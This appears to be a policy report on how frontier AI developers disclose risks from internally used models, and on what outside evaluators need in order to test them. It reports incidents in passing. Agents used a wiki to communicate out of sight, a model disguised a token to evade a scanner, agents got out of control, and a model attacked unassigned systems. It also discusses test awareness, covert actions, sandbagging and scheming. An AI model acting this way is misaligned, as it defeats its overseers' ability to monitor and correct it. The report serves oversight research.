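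Anthropic also reported that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* noted that when computing served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, which makes the figure conservative. Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly, and Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reported that the company had urged other leading developers to do the same. Figures from different companies would be comparable only if the companies classified the work and the computing in the same way.

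### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind publishes a model card, its equivalent of a system card, when it releases a model. Charnock and colleagues cite the Gemini 3.1 Pro card as an example of the now standard practice of reporting benchmark results at launch. These results are easier to check than most reports on internal use, because customers can rerun public tests on a released model, but they are published only after internal use has begun.

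*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* compares Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on whether outsiders can tell how useful a model's reasoning text is for monitoring it. It proposes disclosures about how natural and faithful the text is, how well monitors detect problems, and the uplift from monitoring. None of the three developers published the full set. Google and Meta have also let METR, an outside evaluator, assess internal models, so some of the public information about their internal models comes from METR.

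The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked companies about internal deployment. Its published table of self-reported answers has columns for OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta.

Companies gave different answers on whether outsiders finish safety tests before broad internal deployment. One said they do, another said they finish afterwards, and a third said that only the tests for cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) are finished before deployment. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the same question in an earlier edition, the answers also included "partial" and "after".

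Risk management requirements for internal deployment varied just as widely. One company had no formal requirements, while another required the same effort as for external deployment. OpenAI wrote that models at or approaching the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them. It said it had no such model at the time.

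The survey also listed specific safeguards for companies to choose from. One company said it restricted access to helpful-only models and kept logs of internal use for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred to its previous answer instead of choosing from the list, which left unclear what it required below the Critical level. This matters because OpenAI said it paused the long-running model over its conduct, not a capability rating. OpenAI's answer is also out of date, since the company disclosed preliminary evidence in August 2026 that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

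### What to publish, and in what form

Companies withhold information mainly because publishing it may reveal trade secrets, weaken security, help people misuse a model, or intensify competition. Even METR, which wants more transparency about internal models, accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and does not ask developers to share everything. In the public version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse. It said it also redacted text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it, a judgment that leaves the company to weigh its own interests against the public's.

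How much force each reason has depends on the form of the disclosure.

| Disclosure | Trade secrets | Security | Misuse | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | May reveal how well new methods work | Can show thieves which model to target | Usually little help to an attacker | Gives rivals a precise target |
| Range or comparison | Hides most of the detail | Still points to a valuable model | Very little help | Shows a lead but not its exact size |
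| Threshold crossed | Reveals little about methods | Advertises a model that needs strong protection | Signals that a dangerous ability is possible | May push rivals to catch up |
| Incident | May expose internal tools and workflows | Exposes flaws that the company has not fixed | Can teach a way round safeguards | Gives rivals little technical help |

An exact score is most useful when outsiders need to follow a trend, as with Anthropic's index, but elsewhere a range may be enough. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic found its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. Anthropic had earlier reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff using Mythos Preview. The two figures measure different things, since people can finish tasks faster while computing or decisions still hold up the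 research as a whole. For a government worried about the pace of AI development, the rough upper limit on research speed is more useful than the more precise productivity figure.

The case for announcing that a model has crossed a threshold is stronger, because the company has usually said in advance what the threshold means. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, outsiders could look up which safeguards the company had promised. The announcement came before the release and included no details that would help an attacker. Competitors also learned that such a model was possible, but if a company plans to sell the model, they will soon find that out anyway.

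Incident reports let other developers test their own systems for the same failures. The security objection to publishing them is serious at first, but much weaker once the company has fixed the flaw. If a company says nothing, outsiders may uncover the incident themselves, as they did with OpenAI's "wiki incident", in which its agents used a dormant German software wiki as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. CTech reported that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI then acknowledged that the industry needed to be more open about such episodes, and by mid-September it had published six reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour and promised more.

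A company reporting incidents also has to state what it searched. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs after its models caused three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of test those runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, readers cannot calculate a meaningful incident rate.

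Companies may also stay silent to protect their reputation, which is not one of the four reasons. Charnock and colleagues would let third parties keep some reviews confidential so that companies cooperate more openly. Confidential reviews may help a company fix its problems, but the public and other developers would not learn about those problems unless someone published a summary.

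## What laws and government agreements require

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to send a state agency summaries of the risks from their internal models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but the EU's rules cover internal models less directly. The public gets only a description of how each company manages risk and a report on each model at release.

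### The rules compared

The three state laws apply to the same few companies. They cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the main duties apply only if the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model, so it includes models that a company never sells.

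In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duties for general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can meet them. The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
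| Internal models covered? | Yes | Yes, with a link to New York | Yes | Probably, once the company puts them to its own use |
| Report on internal use | Summary of any catastrophic risk assessment | Same as California | Periodic summary | Mainly a general safety framework |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency; also the attorney general for audits and incidents | EU AI Office |
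| How often | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Periodic summaries, yearly audits | After material changes |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Duty applies throughout the model's life |
| Public? | Framework and release reports only | Framework and release reports only | Also a summary of each audit | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
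| Outside evaluation | Company must describe its use | Company must describe its use | Yearly compliance audit | Expected, with exceptions |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Same as California | Sensitive parts of published audits | Sensitive commercial and security details |

### How the state laws work

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore give an unreleased model to METR for evaluation without having to publish anything. If it gives the same model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, it must publish a transparency report by the time they get access. The largest developers must also summarise their risk assessments in this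 report and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

The company must publish a framework that explains how it manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights. The Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries of the company's risk assessments, and those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

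An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. According to California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), late amendments also removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

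When a company removes something from a published document, the law requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, so readers should at least be able to see that something is missing. The company must also keep the original for five years. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a company can defend a statement it made reasonably and in good faith.

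Few incidents with internal models have to be reported, because most categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised a token to get past a scanner, might fit the first part of that definition, but the company would still have to judge whether the risk was high enough.

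New York copied most of this, but the text published by the New York State Senate gives regulators more control. Developers need the new office's agreement to report on any schedule other than a quarterly one. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could ask for more disclosure without passing another law. The exemption from public records requests cites the section on frameworks, but the duty to submit internal-use summaries is in the next section. This looks like a drafting error, but a journalist's lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries.

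Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* found no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and its own framework. The framework has to cover internal use, so the audit should too. However, an auditor could approve a company that follows a weak framework. BillTrack50 (2026) also lists periodic summaries among the duties of large developers.

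Law firms disagree about when most duties under the Illinois act begin and what the state will receive. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates most duties from 2028, whereas Wilson Sonsini dates most from January 2027. According to National Law Review, the emergency agency and the attorney general will receive full audit reports, and the public will receive redacted summaries. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the agency, the attorney general and the public will all receive summarised and redacted reports. If Hunton is right, regulators will have no more information to check than the public has.

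### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the California, New York and EU rules and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It finds that internal models can escape oversight because the scope of the rules is unclear, assessments go out of date as models change, and regulators do not know which models exist.

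State laws in California and New York require a developer's framework to explain how the company reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model or use it "extensively" internally. Neither state defines "extensively", which leaves the laws' scope unclear. The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use, or how much the company relies on the results, so a developer could call months of heavy use an extended trial.

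It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, that treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal models would qualify, because internal use usually involves connecting a model to tools and company networks. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this does not cover developing commercial models.

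They also say that developers owe the EU a detailed Model Report only when placing a model on the market, so for internal-only models regulators mainly see the general safety framework. This seems inconsistent with their reading, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report would seem to be due as well. Regulators or courts will have to settle this.

The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But its ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company that kept a model internal could ignore the bill for years without triggering the ban.

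An assessment can go out of date as a developer retrains its model. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for AI research until September, retrains it every week and never sells it. In California and New York, the company never has to publish a transparency report, because it never deploys the model. Its framework must say when a modified model needs new disclosures, but those disclosures are the same transparency reports that the company doesn't have to publish.

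The only remaining disclosures are the quarterly summaries to the regulator, and the company will go through about 13 versions between summaries. If the model improves at the recent rate of 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch's index, each version gains less than 0.3 points, which the developer could honestly call minor, but the gain over the quarter is about 3.5 to 3.8 points. The laws also require only a summary of "any assessment", so a company that assessed the January version and none of the later ones could argue in July that it had nothing new to summarise.

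The EU Code handles this case better, if it applies. Developers must update their reports when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their earlier case for safety. Kwon and Casper's examples of such changes are access to more tools and an increase in inference computing. If the company gave the model new tools in February, it could have to update its report before the end of the quarter. But the company decides what is material, and it can still judge 13 small changes separately. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring developers to compare each version with the last one they assessed, rather than with the previous week's version.

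The lack of information may be the hardest gap to close. Users, researchers and competitors examine a model once a company releases it, but not while it remains internal. Regulators can demand documents only if they know which company to ask and what to ask for. New York's register lists the companies but not their internal models. In California and New York, regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither state's law gives them a way to verify what they are told. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

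California relies partly on employees to fill the gap. Its law, SB 53, protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report concerns, while New York's law has no such protection. Late amendments to SB 53 removed this protection for contractors, who can include outside evaluators.

Kwon and Casper described the law as it stood in January 2026, before Illinois adopted its audits. An auditor with good access could check whether a company's summaries match its records. Better summaries would also help, and Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single report for California, New York and the EU. The report would focus on a developer's most capable or riskiest internal model, and details about insider threats would go mainly to regulators.

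### Testing agreements with governments

Some government testers see far more of a model than these laws require, but only because the company agrees. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, which test advanced models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they received.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past OpenAI's protections in about half of its attempts. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

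The UK institute worked on safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the launch of GPT-5 that August. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and prototypes of the safeguards. The institute could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI switched off some protections so that testers could attack the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again.

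The public learned much less. OpenAI reported that the institute had filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI described the fixes in general terms. It had good reason not to publish working attacks, but it also gave no success rates for them. Only OpenAI reported the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The work also concerned products being prepared for customers, and OpenAI did not describe any test of how its own staff used the models.

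The UK institute published more itself a year later, in September 2026, when it reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra that it had tested in simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In some runs the model attacked systems outside its assigned targets without being asked, and it did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Results obtained without safeguards help in judging internal risk, but the institute released these more than three weeks after OpenAI began the rollout, too late for the first customers to consider them.

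The US government has also tried to widen this kind of testing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered that a voluntary system be created for the federal government to review frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties.

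The accord omits most of what an outside evaluator would need to know. It neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also doesn't specify what makes an auditor independent, how often audits take place or what the auditor may see. The auditor reports to the company's board committee and has no stated duty to publish anything or inform the government.

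The audit standard is also weak. Auditors are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what each control is intended to do, so a monitor designed to catch only crude misbehaviour would pass. The companies promised to monitor models "during training and deployment", but the accord does not specify whether deployment includes internal use, which California's definition of the term does not cover.

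The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law. In November, OpenAI announced agreements to give four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, deeper access, and said that this work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord does not commit the signatories to tell the public anything, so how much the public learns will depend on those agreements.

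### The FRONTIER Act and California's lawsuit

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would make outside evaluation compulsory nationwide. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary critical of the bill, large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their published frameworks. Very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to judge whether the framework itself is adequate, including for models used inside the company. This is a harder test than the compliance audit in Illinois. PolicyRisk adds that the verifiers would conduct reviews at least every six months and get timely access to unredacted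 materials.

The original bill would also have overridden state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. A single federal standard would spare companies from reporting to several states, but it could also have ended the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These disclosure and audit requirements would cover the kind of internal use that outsiders find hardest to see.

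At the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because Trump remains president. If the current Congress ends without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

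California is also trying to use older laws against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing. In the complaint, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wrote that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

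The suit has already added to the public record. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, which no outside evaluator has the power to do.

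OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and surrender profits. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, but did not mention outside evaluators. No court has ruled on the claims. If the case goes to trial, OpenAI may have to produce internal records that SB 53 does not require it to make public.

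## Choosing the access an outside evaluator needs

Existing laws don't specify what an outside evaluator should be able to see. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so evaluators and developers have to work out the details. It helps to start with the question the evaluator wants to answer, because different questions require very different evidence.

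| Question | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Can customers get dangerous help from the product? | Interface to a near-final version with its safeguards on |
| Does the model have a dangerous ability? | A version that does not refuse, with filters off, ideally with fine-tuning |
| Does the model hide its aims or behave better when tested? | Raw chain of thought, several checkpoints, model internals |
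| What does the model do in the company's own work? | Usage logs and monitoring records |
| Would the company's controls stop a misbehaving model? | Details of the controls, staff interviews, permission to attack them |

### What each kind of access shows and exposes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) catalogued most of the options in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The simplest is an interface like the one customers use, where the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. This "black-box" access is enough to find obvious flaws, and it exposes little beyond the model's existence and abilities. But when the tests find no problem, the result is hard to interpret, because safeguards may hide an ability and request limits may prevent the evaluator from running enough tests for reliable statistics.

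A helpful-only version makes hidden abilities easier to find, particularly if the developer also switches off its classifiers. But it would also give a malicious evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, a model that would help with a cyberattack.

A model may also fail a test on purpose. Its raw chain of thought sometimes includes a decision to underperform or a statement that it seems to be in a test. Developers worry that competitors who obtained raw chains of thought in bulk could train their own models on them.

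A model's written reasoning may not show that it is aware of being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. Such awareness can change test results. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed the passages in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned about being tested, and the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an ordinary interface does not allow.

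Developers can grant access to model internals piece by piece. Log-probabilities show how likely each token was under the model, so an evaluator can estimate the model's tendencies from fewer runs. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. Activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to each token, may reveal that it recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention this. Developers can also "steer" a model by changing its activations. Anthropic used steering to suppress test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour then increased.

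Access to internals also reveals the most about how a model is built. Researchers have used log-probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture. A skilled attacker might recover some of a model's weights from its activations and its gradients, which show how a change in each weight would affect the output. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators run only certain operations on it.

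Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. System cards often describe the internal tests, so evaluators can use them to request specific kinds of access. The rule is less useful when the developer's own testing was superficial.

Information about training data helps evaluators guess what a model may have learned. A list of excluded topics is a rough guide, while knowing how much of the data has both peaceful and harmful uses lets evaluators design more targeted tests. Samples of the data might show that a faulty dataset caused an unwanted behavior. But they can also reveal how the company selects and cleans its data, which rivals would like to copy. As of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than an outline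 of its training data.

Usage logs are especially valuable for internal models. A personal post on the forum LessWrong, *blind deep deployment evals for control and sabotage*, pointed out that outside auditors cannot see how companies deploy their models internally and have to guess or use proxies. Logs would show what a model does with real tools and credentials, but they could also reveal source code, research plans and customers' data.

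One compromise is for outsiders to write the analysis and the company to run it. The video platform Dailymotion tried this in 2023 with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying private data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how researchers prepared their code on mock data, and Dailymotion then approved it and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote suggestive videos. But Dailymotion could have refused any question, which would be a serious weakness in an investigation of a company's own failures.

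Documents and staff interviews help evaluators interpret their other evidence. An internal report might show that the company tested a model only with its safeguards on, and an employee might explain why a colleague dropped a test. Reports and interviews can also reveal safeguard weaknesses or valuable training methods. A company that prefers not to share its reports can give a short assurance instead. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is easy to give, but the evaluator can't verify it.

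### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues grouped these options into three levels and matched each to a standard in the EU Code.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Interface, checkpoints, version without refusals, chain of thought, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to filters |
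| Information | System prompt, outline of training data, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and rules for employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or cases where deployment depends on the results |
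| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The mapping is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and part of it is inferred. For instance, the Code requires companies to give outsiders the least restricted versions of a model, with chains of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks are similar. They considered AL2 clearly feasible for companies but AL3 more speculative, because they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods, which use full access to a model's internals, on a closed model.

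An agreement that uses these labels should still list each item of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopted the three levels for RUSI, a British defence think tank, but moved raw chains of thought and system prompts from AL1 to AL2, so a developer and an evaluator could both agree to "AL1" and expect different things. The levels also omit usage logs and staff interviews, because Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator studying internal deployment has to request the logs and interviews separately.

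### How long evaluators get

Evaluators seldom get twenty business days (four weeks) to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists published testing windows from system cards and evaluators' reports, compiled with an AI model's help and some spot checks. The list omits models whose developers disclosed no duration, so it may not represent the whole industry.

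| Model and release date | Evaluator | Published window |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
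| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | Eight days |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. For other models, evaluators can have less time for testing than the period between first access and launch, since they may have to stop earlier or switch to a new checkpoint. Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

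Some evaluators get no access before a model's release. The UK institute had none before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released in September 2026, although similar US organisations did have access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the Financial Times.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run their existing tests and try some basic attacks. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators seldom have time to design new methods, build software that helps the model perform at its best, or repeat tests that went wrong. Extra documents are also less useful when evaluators don't have time to read them. It is therefore easier to show in a short test that a model has a problem than to rule one out.

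Longer windows take more of the developer's staff time and can delay a launch. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the results no longer apply to the released version. If a developer can't offer more time, it can partly compensate by providing log-probabilities, which reduce the number of runs needed, or better information about the model.

### How many runs it takes to find rare behaviour

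Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 tasks and it never sabotages one. If it sabotages a proportion p of all tasks, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no sabotage in n runs is:

(1 − p)^n

If a behavior occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in 300 runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. After n clean runs, the highest rate still possible at that confidence level is about 3/n.

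If the model sabotages one task in 10,000, an evaluator has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999^300) of seeing sabotage at least once in 300 runs, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. If a company's agents carried out a million such tasks, they would sabotage about 100 of them.

Rates this low occur in practice. One example is the rate at which Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions, but Anthropic measured it per output. A long task contains many outputs, so the rate per task could be higher.

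Whether 30,000 runs are feasible depends on how long each one takes. With 100 running at once, ten-minute tasks would take about two days and eight-hour tasks would take 100 days. The evaluator would also have to check the results. If one run in 10,000 were a real case, the evaluator would have about three to find, and an automated checker that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would add about 300 false alarms.

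The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator learns much less from repeating 30 prompts a thousand times each than from trying 30,000 different tasks. If the model recognises the test and behaves better, more runs won't correct for that.

Deeper access can reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. When a harmful act depends on a single choice, such as whether to enter a forbidden command, evaluators might read a 0.01% chance directly from log-probabilities. This works less well for sabotage spread over a long task, where usage logs may be the only large enough sample. Evaluators can then replay the sessions in which something went wrong.

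### The case against testing only the final checkpoint

Even a long test of the finished model could miss scheming, according to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). A scheming model would escape detection if it chose its moments well enough to avoid obvious misbehaviour under oversight and reasoned too obscurely for anyone to predict its behaviour in other circumstances. The final checkpoint might meet both conditions when an earlier one did not. For example, a model might reason openly during training about gaming the process to protect its goals, and further training might then hide that reasoning without changing the goals.

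Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine all of post-training. They would test intermediate checkpoints for a sudden rise in power-seeking or attempts to game the training. They would also inspect the training data, because a model that was repeatedly rewarded for scheming during training is more worrying than one that schemes in an artificial test.

Finally, evaluators would review how the developer responded to warning signs. Engineers who see alarming reasoning may add training examples in which the reasoning looks better. One such fix may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned mainly to produce reasoning that looks acceptable. An evaluator who sees only the final checkpoint cannot know how many times engineers made these fixes.

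The argument depends on scheming being easier to spot during training, and Apollo says it is very uncertain whether it is. Apollo also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, which makes it hard to know whether a test for one works. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it intends to carry out these assessments. An alarming checkpoint would not prove that the final model is dangerous, because later training might have fixed the problem.

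Staff may already be using early checkpoints of internal models for real work, which is a reason to test them whether or not scheming is a concern. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested testing a model when it exceeds the previous state of the art during training, and again when it gets new tools or changes significantly in other ways.

Apollo argues that outside evaluation need not delay a release, because evaluators can work while training continues. Developers would still have to spend staff time supervising them, although a dedicated liaison and standard procedures would reduce the burden. Apollo doubts that offering to find costly training errors would persuade developers to grant access, because developers know their own systems better than evaluators do and already look for the errors that hurt their products.

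The easiest way to start is for the evaluator to send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on its own checkpoints. The evaluator gets the transcripts but can't follow up on a surprising result, and has to trust the developer to run the tests properly. Direct access to the checkpoints solves the first problem. For access to training data, Apollo suggests starting with the data from an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

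### Keeping shared access secure

Developers have good reason to worry about security. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite this leak as an example of accidental exposure, one of seven security risks they identified after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The others are theft of the model, reconstruction of its methods, tampering, bypassed safeguards, stolen credentials and access that remains open after a project ends.

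The report had Google's support. It acknowledges that some of these threats are hypothetical, and many of its real examples come from fields other than AI evaluation. Still, it usefully corrects the idea that black-box access is always low-risk, because someone who stole the login to a version without refusals could do damage without the weights.

RUSI proposes matching technical, procedural and contractual controls to each risk and making the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for them. Evaluators would get only the access and data their work requires, for a limited time, and both sides would assume that someone will break in and plan accordingly. For a test of a model without refusals, this could mean accounts that expire automatically and a record of every request. Such controls are routine in cybersecurity, so the developer does not have to invent them for each evaluation.

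Technical controls protect some kinds of secrets better than others. Apollo Research distinguishes "diffuse" secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from "concentrated" ones, which fit into a few sentences. Training data and chains of thought are diffuse, so a developer can let evaluators study them on its own computers and limit how much data leaves. A new training method is concentrated, so an evaluator can remember it and network controls can't contain it. Process reviews and staff interviews can reveal concentrated secrets, so they rely more on NDAs, especially if the evaluator also works for competitors.

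Evaluators also have information to keep confidential, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) emphasised in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in its training data, even by accident, and the next model's scores will be less reliable.

A secure enclave can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. It is a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts data in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Before uploading anything, the developer and the evaluator check that this fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs only code that both have approved, releases the agreed results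 and shuts down.

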